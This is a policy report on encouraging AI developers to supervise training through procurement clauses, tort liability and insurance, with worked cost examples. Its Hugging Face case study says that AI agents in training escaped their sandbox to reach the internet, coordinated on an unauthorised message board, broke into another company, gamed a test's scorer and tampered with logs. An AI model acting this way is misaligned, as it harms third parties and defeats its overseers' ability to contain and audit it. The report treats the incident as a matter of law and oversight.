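Inspectors could check a random sample of jobs instead of every job. If a developer had left 10% of its jobs unmonitored, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them 99.5% of the time. If it had left only 1% unmonitored, the chance would fall to about 40%, so finding rare but serious gaps would require a larger sample. Inspectors would also need a complete list of jobs, which they could compare with records of the developer's computer use.

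Repayment alone would be a weak deterrent. A developer that took the $31 million and skipped the supervision would save $30 million a year. If it had to repay only the $31 million when caught, cheating would be profitable unless the chance of being caught was at least about 97%. Under the False Claims Act it could owe three times that amount, or $93 million, and a chance of about one in three would be enough to make cheating unprofitable. Losing the contract would add to the deterrent.

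The act works best when a statement is clearly true or false. A court can decide whether a monitor ran on a particular job more easily than whether a company made "reasonable efforts" to train an accurate model, so the clause requires figures and dates. Figures can still mislead, because a developer could buy thousands of hours of careless review.

### Would smaller developers lose out?

Large companies can spread the fixed cost of qualifying over more sales. A start-up that could earn only $5 million a year from government work would have no reason to spend tens of millions to qualify. The Coalition (2026), an association of government contractors, warned GSA that needlessly burdensome terms can drive companies out of the government market. PSC (2026), another trade body, asked for a phased start and a lighter compliance burden.

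Some of the cost is lower for smaller developers. A start-up that did a tenth as much reinforcement learning as the developer in the worked example would pay about $1.1 million for monitoring instead of $11 million. The clause should therefore set the share of training to monitor rather than the amount to spend. It should also scale the payment with the cost of supervision, or a small developer could collect far more than it spends. Delay is a bigger problem because a young company may depend on one product and have little cash to survive a late release.

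The clause should also leave out companies that build products on someone else's model. Mondaq gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the government. Under the March draft, that company would have been responsible for its AI provider's compliance, though it had no practical way to check. Only the company that trained the model can reliably state how the training was supervised, so it should sign the statement and bear the liability, even if it sells through others.

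### Would developers build a separate government version?

A developer might meet the government's requirements with a separate model and leave its commercial models unchanged. Anthropic has already offered a version of Claude for government customers. Suppose the government accounts for 5% of a developer's business and risk is proportional to use. Supervising a separate government model more closely might cost $20 million a year and avoid $5 million in expected losses, $1.5 million of which the developer would otherwise bear. Its net cost would be $18.5 million, compared with $30 million for supervising all its models more closely.

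The developer would choose the separate version, and society would lose $95 million of the $100 million benefit. This is why the proposed clause also covers models the government doesn't buy. Developers could still make special versions for agencies, but they would have to supervise their other models too.

GSA has moved in the opposite direction. Its final clause passes requirements on to subcontractors only if they handle government data. In a comment that FedScoop quotes, Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The rule makes sense for protecting data, but it would defeat a requirement to supervise training, because most training happens before the government enters any data.

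Developers would probably object that the government was using a contract to regulate their private business. They could decline the contract, but if the government attached the clause to all its AI purchases, refusing would shut them out of the entire federal market. An optional payment would be easier to defend than a ban on buying from developers that refuse.

### What if the next administration wants something else?

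GSA issued its clause as a temporary change to its purchasing rules, ahead of formal rulemaking, and it remains in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent. A new administration could change the clause again or interpret it differently. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that the accuracy requirement still left officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor", though less than earlier drafts had. Others worried about the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", because officials could apply that phrase to almost any view they disliked.

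Uncertainty about whether a contract will continue raises the profit it must offer to justify spending on supervision. If there is a 20% chance each year that the government suspends the contract for reasons unrelated to the developer's conduct, the required profit rises from $30 million to $37.5 million. The government's right to suspend use at any time adds to this uncertainty.

A fixed term would help. The government could promise to make the supervision payment for five years and to cover the developer's unrecovered costs if the government cancelled early. Congress could also write the requirement into law, so that a new administration could not repeal it on its own.

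Precise requirements would also limit political misuse. An official who disliked a model's answers could claim they lacked objectivity, but would find it harder to say the same of a log of which training jobs had a monitor.

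## When does liability law reward careful supervision?

A procurement condition binds only developers that want government business, but any developer whose model harms someone can face a lawsuit. Tort law lets people claim damages from whoever harmed them, even without a contract between them. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the company can sue the agent's developer. How much the threat of a lawsuit encourages closer supervision depends on what the victim has to prove and how much the developer can pay.

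### Negligence and strict liability

Under the law of negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Suppose a precaution costs *B* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* by *P*. Omitting it is negligent if

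*B* < *P* × *L*

In the invented case, *B* is $60 million and *P* × *L* is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, so a developer that omits closer supervision is negligent. The formula also applies to parts of a precaution. If the developer buys supervision in three $20 million steps, and the third prevents only $20 million of expected loss, a developer that stopped after the second would not be negligent.

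Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. It still gains from supervision, because accidents become rarer.

| Developer's yearly cost, including expected damages | Without closer supervision | With closer supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case (developer bears 30% of losses) | $60 million | $90 million |
| Negligence | $200 million | $60 million |
| Strict liability | $200 million | $160 million |

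The last two rows assume that courts always discover what a developer omitted and that the developer pays in full. Negligence leaves more room for error than strict liability. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so closer supervision is worthwhile as long as courts catch a careless developer more than 30% of the time. Under strict liability, it is worthwhile only if the developer expects to bear more than 60% of any loss. Negligence loses this advantage if courts often blame careful developers by mistake.

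Strict liability also affects whether a company trains models at all. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants strict liability for advanced AI, explained in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that a negligence court considers whether a driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk. The weaker developer described earlier, which earns $120 million a year, would close under strict liability, as it would under a Pigouvian tax. Under negligence, it would supervise closely, keep $60 million and leave outsiders with $100 million of expected losses. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of AI's benefits to outsiders.

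Weil's main objection to negligence liability is that victims must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, which is hard when nobody knows how to build a safe system. This is easier for some kinds of supervision, such as monitoring, because a lawyer can ask whether a monitor ran during a training job and whether rival developers used one. It is much harder to show that better feedback on research plans would have changed what a model did months later. Ramakrishnan would relax the requirement when a model did something that closely resembled a crime, so that a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence of which precautions it had omitted.

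### Why a developer may pay less than the harm it causes

**Causation** is hard to prove even when the carelessness is obvious. In most civil cases, the victim must show that the omission more likely than not caused the harm. In the invented case, closer supervision halves the risk from 2% to 1%, so there is a 50% chance that it would have prevented any particular accident. That is just short of the standard, so with no other evidence the developer would win every case. If supervision cut the risk to 0.9% instead, the chance would be 55% and the developer would lose every case. With detailed logs, a court could determine whether a monitor would have caught the behaviour.

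Users may share the blame with the developer. In May 2026 the family of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had helped the alleged gunman plan the attack (Brown 2026, *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*). In most US states, a victim can collect the full award from any one of the parties responsible, who can then pursue the others. Other states make each defendant pay only for its share of the fault. If a jury in one of those states assigned 40% of the fault to the developer in the invented case, the developer would pay too little of the loss to justify closer supervision.

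Unclear duties can also weaken the incentive to supervise carefully. Courts are setting the limits of AI liability case by case, and Och expects in *Negligence & AI* that rules will differ between jurisdictions. A developer may decide that no court will require a particular kind of review. But uncertainty can also make a developer more careful than the law requires, since falling slightly short could cost it billions.

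**Delay** makes damages cheaper for the developer. At an interest rate of 10%, a $10 billion payment due in five years costs $6.2 billion today. If the victims also had only a 50% chance of winning, the developer would expect to bear about 31% of the loss, close to the 30% in the invented case. Courts sometimes add interest, which would offset part of the saving from delay.

### When the loss exceeds what the developer owns

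A company worth $50 billion that causes a $1 trillion loss can pay at most 5% of it. Suppose closer supervision cuts the yearly chance of such a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. That reduction is worth $500 million a year to society but only $25 million to the company, so the company would not spend $60 million a year on the supervision. Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof, because it can't pay what a court might order.

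Weil also argues in Noema that once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, any further increase is "irrelevant" to its financial interests. A safeguard that reduced the loss from $1 trillion to $500 billion would save the company nothing if either loss would bankrupt it.

The largest developers are now worth much more than $50 billion. On paper, Anthropic's reported valuation of over $900 billion would cover most of a $1 trillion loss. But that valuation depends on future profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out, and a court can collect only what is left. Some losses would also be far larger than $1 trillion. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

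The law could make all frontier developers share the damages that the responsible company can't pay. Five companies worth $50 billion each could together cover 25% of $1 trillion in damages. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make riskier companies pay more, using a formula based on measures such as computing power and AI revenue. But two developers of the same size would pay the same even if one supervised training more closely, so the formula would have to include supervision to reward it.

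### Damages for a catastrophe that nearly happened

Weil's own proposal is to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Weil would use them when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that shows it could have caused a disaster. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some become ill. The developer could not have ruled out that such a system would do something much worse.

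Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, calculates each victim's award as

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or releasing the system. *C*ₚ is the victim's compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm the system was expected to cause. *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against the victim's injury also reduce the risk of disaster. If halving the expected injury also halves the risk of disaster, *E*ₚ is 1, but if it reduces that risk by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

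Suppose the system had a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so that *N* is $1 billion, and its expected compensable harm was $200 million. Patients who win $20 million in compensation have suffered a tenth of the expected compensable harm. If their injuries are as closely related to the risk of disaster as the average compensable harm is, they also receive a tenth of *N*, or $100 million, in punitive damages. If the relationship is twice as strong, they receive $200 million. A developer that expects such awards would save about $500 million by halving the risk of disaster, far more than closer supervision costs.

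The calculation works only if *C*ₜ is the harm expected in advance. Suppose the $200 million represents a 20% chance of $1 billion in compensable harm. If that harm occurs, the formula gives $5 billion in punitive damages. With an 80% chance of no award, the average is the correct $1 billion. Weil suggests at one point that courts could estimate the compensable harm the system actually did. The punitive award would then be $1 billion if the harm occurred and $200 million on average, so the developer would again pay too little.

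Very large risks can still justify awards that a company can't pay. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people would count as $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify an award of $80 billion, more than the $50 billion company could pay. This is one reason Weil also wants to require developers to carry insurance.

Critics doubt that a jury could estimate such risks. Weil replies that juries already put a price on pain and suffering, and that their errors matter little if overestimates are as likely as underestimates. This reply is weaker for awards near the limit of what a company can pay, because bankruptcy caps the overestimates and they no longer balance the underestimates. Weil also argues that regulators face a harder task than juries, because they have to know both how large the risk is and which precautions would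 work.

Existing law is a bigger obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. The US Supreme Court has indicated that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, which would rule out the $200 million award in the example. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the changes he wants.

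The proposal also depends on developers expecting small accidents before large ones. A developer might learn to prevent the small ones without making a disaster less likely. Weil tries to discourage this with larger awards for harms closely related to the risk of disaster, but in a post for the Institute for Law & AI he concedes that liability works poorly for disasters that come without warning signs. Liability also can't make a developer pay for the risks its rivals take to catch up.

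### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of smaller accident Weil had in mind. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and the models searched for answers outside the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Agents in training began leaving one another notes on an internal server, which became an unauthorised message board |
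| 26 May | Agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the server failed, staff found that someone had taken control of it and shut it down. Cybersecurity tests resumed two days later |
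| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were probably responsible |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

In a negligence case, Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have stopped the test on 27 June. Suppose stopping would have cost $1 million and a break-in would cost others $50 million (both invented figures). Under the Hand formula, OpenAI would be negligent if stopping would have cut the chance of a break-in by more than 2 percentage points. Whether it met that threshold depends on what its staff should have understood at the time. OpenAI wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its defence, it could point out that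 the agents used previously unknown flaws and that it strengthened the server's security before resuming the tests.

It would be harder to show that poor supervision of training caused the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Some of the agents involved had trained while the message board was in use, and several of their practice tasks were impossible to complete as intended. Better vetting of those tasks might have prevented the break-in, but a court would need to know how much the tasks contributed to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that helped investigate the incident, wants future inquiries to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular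 training runs.

The evidence about monitoring is stronger. OpenAI ran the review system it uses in its products on records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. That would help Hugging Face prove causation. OpenAI could reply that it had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, but this doesn't explain why it couldn't have used a monitor that raised alarms without blocking anything.

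Hugging Face's losses were economic, and American courts are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow such claims when a model behaves like a serious human wrongdoer, as these agents did. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness, but this would apply only if a court classed the test as abnormally dangerous. Porcaro favours such a rule in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, while Weil thinks courts are unlikely to adopt one soon.

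A near-miss award would depend mainly on the experts' estimates of the risk. If the tests carried a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, *N* would be $10 million. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $1 billion. In Planned Obsolescence, one of the independent investigators called the incident "a major warning shot". But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents were trying to trick the test's scoring program. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that cheating on a test is far from causing a catastrophe.

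### The law in late 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on liability for AI, so most claims rely on state tort law. Many recent lawsuits also use product liability, under which a company that sells a defective product can owe damages. A claim about a product's design often requires the victim to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to the negligence test even though the name "product liability" suggests strict liability.

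In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida allowed claims about a chatbot's design to proceed. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, are suing OpenAI for negligence and product liability, according to Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes similar claims in *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, over the death of a 23-year-old user. These cases may establish whether a chatbot is a product, but because they concern harm to users, they won't decide whether a developer owes strangers closer supervision of training. Product liability also normally requires a commercial sale, and the main model in the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

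Federal bills take different approaches. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over unsafe designs. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers that publish technical details of their models from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, focuses on audits of the largest developers. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

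A Rhode Island bill, S0358, comes closer to strict liability. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains that the bill would make developers pay for injuries to non-users if the AI's actions would count as negligent or intentional had a person taken them. The victim would not have to show what went wrong in training.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but they don't have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may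 remove this defence in some cases.

The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it, mainly for death, injury and damage to private property or data. Companies must rely on national law. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability*.

### What could supervision records do in court?

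Good records can show that a developer took reasonable care. A company that followed a recognised standard, such as NIST's risk framework, can use this in its defence. But it can't rely solely on doing what its rivals do. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio, although most tugboats lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

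The same records can also help plaintiffs, because an alert that staff dismissed shows that the company knew something was wrong and may even support a claim of recklessness. Suppose closer supervision in the invented case still halves the risk, but its logs raise the developer's expected share of any loss from 30% to 60%. The developer would then expect to pay $60 million in damages with or without closer supervision, so it would save nothing. If good records instead reduced its share to 10%, it would save $50 million, almost enough to cover the cost of the supervision.

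This is why Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A company can also choose how it investigates. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside lawyers, which can make some of their work confidential under US law, though not the underlying logs. It also limited two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examining events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the warnings in May and the decision of 27 June.

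Courts can reduce the advantage companies gain from knowing less. Under the EU directive, a judge can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a victim has made a plausible case, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. American courts can also penalise companies that destroy evidence after they should have expected a lawsuit. Neither rule requires developers to create records, so a contract or regulation might have to. The records must also be secure, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs.

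### Do developers already fear disaster enough?

Sceptics argue that liability would change little because a major accident would already be terrible for a developer. In the invented case, they would be right if a $10 billion accident also cost the developer more than $3 billion in lost business, because that loss, added to the 30% of the harm it expects to pay in damages, would make closer supervision worthwhile. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their 2026 incidents without a court order.

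But the fear of disaster did not prevent those incidents. OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid breaking into another company, and its staff still let the test continue. The incentives may have been too weak, or staff may have misunderstood the warning. Liability would help less with a misunderstanding, although it might encourage better training and clearer rules for stopping a test.

The sceptics' argument is weakest for the largest risks. Weil imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. If the company is worth $50 billion, its own expected loss is $50,000, against an expected gain of $50 billion. At the value of life used earlier, the expected harm to everyone is $80 billion. Ordinary liability would not change the company's decision, because the company can't lose more than it has.

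Lawsuits can also reveal facts that a developer would rather keep private. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August while investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and that other states asked the company to preserve documents. Unlike the independent investigators, a court or attorney general can demand records from May and June.

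## Have cyber insurers managed to price security practices?

Insurance can weaken the threat of a lawsuit because the insurer pays the damages, but the insurer can restore that threat by charging careless companies more. Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, data breaches and computer failures, is a good test of whether insurers can do this for a technology that changes quickly. For most of the history of cyber insurance, insurers rewarded good security only slightly. After heavy losses around 2020, they began to require specific precautions more often, but they still have little evidence of how much each one reduces claims.

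### What people hoped for

In 2001 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that every organisation would insure its network and get a discount for choosing safer software. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, trace how governments in the United States and Europe later adopted the idea. Because an insurer sees losses at thousands of companies, it can in theory compare those that took a precaution with those that didn't, and charge less for the precautions that work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) still counts insurers among the few who can see how security measures affect results.

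The US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting in 2012 on how to expand the cyber insurance market. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that officials expected insurers to keep up with new threats because they could rewrite their policies every year, while a regulation might take many years to pass.

### An invented cyber policy

Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock its files and demand payment, and an attack would cost it $5 million. Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, would cost $20,000 a year and halve the risk. The expected annual loss would fall from $100,000 to $50,000, so an uninsured company would install multi-factor login.

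Now suppose an insurer covers the whole loss for $100,000 a year (ignoring its expenses and profit), whatever precautions the company takes. Multi-factor login no longer saves the company money, so the company doesn't adopt it. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

The insurer could make the company pay the first $2 million of any loss. Multi-factor login would then save the company $20,000 a year, just enough to cover its cost, but the company would have much less protection. Alternatively, the insurer could charge $50,000 to companies with multi-factor login and $100,000 to the rest. To do that, it needs underwriting, in which it assesses each applicant's risk and decides whether to offer cover, at what price and on what terms. A traditional policy can offer the discount only during underwriting, as the Institute for Security and Technology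 notes. A company that switched off multi-factor login a month later would therefore keep its discount until renewal.

Without good underwriting, the insurer also faces adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. If half of its customers have multi-factor login and it can't tell which, it must charge everyone the average of $75,000. Careful companies that would pay at most $65,000 for cover then drop out, leaving only careless ones, and the price rises to $100,000.

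Even an accurate discount may do little to change a company's behaviour. Suppose an attack would also cost the company $3 million in lost customers, which the policy doesn't cover. Multi-factor login then saves it $30,000 a year in uninsured losses, so the company would install it without a discount. Woods and Moore compare such discounts to cheap cinema tickets for students, which reward people for studying but don't persuade anyone to enrol. Tax credits have the same additionality problem.

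### How insurers set their prices

US insurers that sell in the regulated part of the market must file their policies, application forms and price formulas with state officials. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) covers 235 of these filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017, which contained 69 different price formulas.

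| How the insurer set the price | Number of formulas |
|---|---|
| One flat price for every client | 15 |
| A flat price adjusted for broad hazard groups | 4 |
| A base price adjusted for factors such as industry, claims history and amount of cover | 11 |
| The same, with further adjustments for security | 39 |

Of the 69 formulas, 30 (43%) did not factor in a client's security practices. The other 39 did, but the client's size often affected the price more. In sample tables from slides by Romanosky and colleagues, the base price rises from $5,000 for a company with up to $100 million in assets to $45,000 for one with up to $100 billion. The insurer multiplies the price by 0.85 for an accounting firm and by 1.2 for a healthcare company. It also multiplies the price by 0.8 to 0.9 if the client has a written security policy and reviews it every year, or by 1.1 to 1.2 if the client does neither.

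If one insurer used all of these tables, a healthcare company with $200 million in assets that wanted $10 million of cover would pay about $40,000 before the security adjustment. The best answers would lower that to about $32,000, and the worst would raise it to about $48,000. One Californian insurer multiplied together several such adjustments, for data, infrastructure, governance and payment cards. On paper, if four of them each ranged from 0.8 to 1.2, the least secure client would pay about five times as much as the most secure.

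However, the adjustments rewarded clients for having written policies as well as for protecting their systems. Romanosky and colleagues analysed 34 application forms, which typically contained 26 questions, and found that insurers usually checked whether a security policy existed but not what it contained. Insurers cared most about how much sensitive data a client held. Most forms covered tools such as antivirus software and firewalls, but fewer covered multi-factor login, and only one covered how much the client spent on security.

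Insurers also based the numbers in their formulas on weak evidence. In 56 filings, they explained to officials how they had chosen their prices. Some used published surveys, some copied competitors, and others relied on their underwriters' judgement or adapted prices from another kind of insurance. One insurer had received no claims in three years. A client can learn very little about whether a precaution works from a 20% discount based on a guess.

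These filings show formulas, not what clients paid. Underwriters could adjust prices, and insurers sold a good deal of cyber cover outside the regulated market. Schwarcz and Wolff state that most insurers simply price by revenue and industry. The 39 formulas with security adjustments suggest that this claim is too sweeping, at least for the regulated market before 2018.

### Why did underwriters ask so little?

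Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London insurance market. The underwriters based discounts on their overall impression of a client's security but couldn't say how much any single measure was worth. One said "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs". Premiums in Romanosky and colleagues' study averaged between $10,000 and $25,000, so even a 10% discount would have saved a typical client at most $2,500, far less than the $20,000 cost of the multi-factor login in the example.

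Brokers, who find insurance for clients, often persuaded underwriters to assess large clients in a meeting or phone call, where some questions went unanswered, instead of having them fill in a form. Brokers also steered applicants towards the insurers that asked the least.

In the example, a careful insurer charges $50,000 and requires multi-factor login, which brings the client's total cost to $70,000. If a rival offers the same cover for $65,000 with no security requirements, the client will choose the rival. A broker who earns a 10% commission also makes $6,500 instead of $5,000. The rival will eventually lose money because its expected claims are $100,000, but that may take years because attacks are rare.

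Insurers put more effort into limiting the damage after an attack by paying for lawyers, investigators and other specialists. All nine underwriters thought this reduced losses. Insurers can see how much a quick response saves, but not which attacks good security prevented.

### What changed after the ransomware losses?

Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020 and caught insurers by surprise. Insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many clients, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that the losses ended a pattern of buyers seeking the lowest prices and laxest standards, and created an opportunity for insurers that could judge risk accurately.

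Raising premiums for every client doesn't reward good security. If the insurer in the example charged every client $300,000, a company would save nothing on its premium by adopting multi-factor login. Refusing to cover companies without it is a much stronger incentive, because a company may need insurance to satisfy its lenders or customers. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that insurers both cut premiums for good security and turn away applicants whose security is too weak.

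Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Insurers probably helped, but regulators and software companies were also promoting it, so its spread doesn't show how much difference insurers made.

Prices began to fall again in 2023 and were still falling in 2025, as insurers competed for clients. Similar competition had earlier led underwriters to ask fewer questions, but there is no clear sign that insurers have dropped their main requirements this time. In October 2025, Schwarcz and Wolff wrote that many still required encryption, firewalls and multi-factor login. But many still relied on questionnaires, because more accurate checks might annoy clients and drive them to a competitor.

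Cyber insurance for individuals seems to offer no discounts for security. In *Insurance vs Digital Harm*, Jain, Hrle and Woods examined 50 American and British home and cyber policies and found no evidence that insurers charged less to people who used antivirus software or multi-factor login. The median cyber policy cost $99 a year, which leaves an insurer almost nothing to spend on checking whether customers use them.

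### Do the required precautions reduce claims?

In *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*, Romanosky (2022) told advisers to the US Department of Labor that insurers did not know which precautions reduce risk the most. He suggested comparing clients' application forms with their later claims to see which measures were associated with fewer breaches. That would be a big improvement, but the results could still be misleading.

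Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients with multi-factor login, who make 120 claims in a year, and 10,000 without it, who make 300. The clients with multi-factor login make 60% fewer claims, but the login may not account for all of the difference, because companies with their own security team are more likely to have it and are also safer for other reasons.

| | Claims with multi-factor login | Claims without it |
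|---|---|---|
| Companies with a security team | 64 from 8,000 clients (0.8%) | 20 from 2,000 clients (1%) |
| Companies without one | 56 from 2,000 clients (2.8%) | 280 from 8,000 clients (3.5%) |
| All companies | 120 from 10,000 clients (1.2%) | 300 from 10,000 clients (3%) |

Among similar companies, multi-factor login prevents only 20% of claims. The rest of the apparent benefit comes from the security teams.

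The misleading figure may be good enough for an insurer. Clients with multi-factor login make 60% fewer claims, so the insurer can profitably charge them less. It can price the practice well without knowing whether the practice makes anyone safer. A government that wants to reduce accidents needs to know this, because if companies without a security team install multi-factor login just to get the discount, their claims will fall by only 20%.

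An insurer could test whether multi-factor login lowers risk by paying for it at a random half of the companies that lack it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in yearly risk from 2% to 1%, the insurer would need about 2,300 companies in each group for a year. If the yearly attack risk were 0.2%, the figure assumed in one formula in Romanosky and colleagues' slides, detecting a halving would take about 23,500 companies in each group.

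Studies by insurers and brokers also need careful reading, because their publishers may profit from the results. Aten and Carr (2022) argue in *Cyber insurance pricing shouldn’t be a secret* that accurate prices require a review of each client's security and technology. They wrote this for Coalition, an insurer that was promoting its own pricing method. Some of the underwriters Woods and Moore interviewed had received advice from security companies in return for recommending them to clients, and some required clients to use those companies' products. An insurer in that position has a reason to exaggerate how well the products work.

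### Missing data and unreliable answers

For a long time, US law required companies to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, and many companies kept those quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Congress ordered wider reporting for critical infrastructure in 2022, two decades after California passed the first breach-notification law. Even good records soon go out of date, because attackers change their methods once a defence becomes common. The ransomware losses surprised insurers partly because earlier claims had mostly involved other kinds of attack.

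The categories insurers use to sort cyber risks may also predict future losses poorly. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why cyber risk classifications may be mispricing insurance cover* reports that researchers in Australia and California tested how well the most widely used categories predict losses, and that the results challenged some of the industry's firmest assumptions.

Lawyers make the gaps in insurers' information worse. After an attack, insurers often supply lawyers to oversee the client's investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because people suing the client could use the record. The insurer then loses the information it needs to set better prices. OpenAI's use of outside lawyers after the Hugging Face break-in could create a similar conflict between defending against lawsuits and learning from what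 happened.

Answers on application forms can also be wrong. A company may honestly answer that it uses multi-factor login but have forgotten some old accounts, and an attacker may need only one unprotected account. Other answers are false. The insurer Columbia Casualty refused to pay a claim from Cottage Health, a healthcare company, partly because Cottage Health had used software so old that its makers no longer fixed security flaws, despite claiming otherwise in its application.

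The threat of refusing a claim should make applicants more honest, but insurers seldom use it. Woods and Moore describe the Cottage Health dispute as the first of its kind and note a widespread view that the client should have negotiated the disputed terms out of its contract. Clients buy insurance to be sure of payment, and they may distrust an insurer that looks for mistakes after an attack. But if insurers always pay, applicants have little reason to check the answers on their applications.

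### When one attack hits every client

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients like the careful company in the example, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million loss. If the attacks are unrelated, the insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $50 million, and the chance of more than 20 claims is below 0.2%. Now suppose all the clients use the same cloud provider, and once in a hundred years a flaw there lets attackers into all of them. The average yearly cost is still $50 million, but the claims come all at once and total $5 billion.

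The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia, damaged companies around the world at the same time. Some insurers refused to pay claims under ordinary property policies, arguing that the attack was an act of war. The drug company Merck sued its insurers, and a New Jersey appeals court ruled in its favour in 2023.

Many cyber insurers now exclude attacks sponsored by governments or aimed at critical infrastructure, and they limit how much cover they sell. These exclusions protect insurers but also reduce the discount they can offer for good security. If the policy excludes half of the attacks that multi-factor login prevents, the insurer in the example can offer a discount of $25,000 instead of $50,000.

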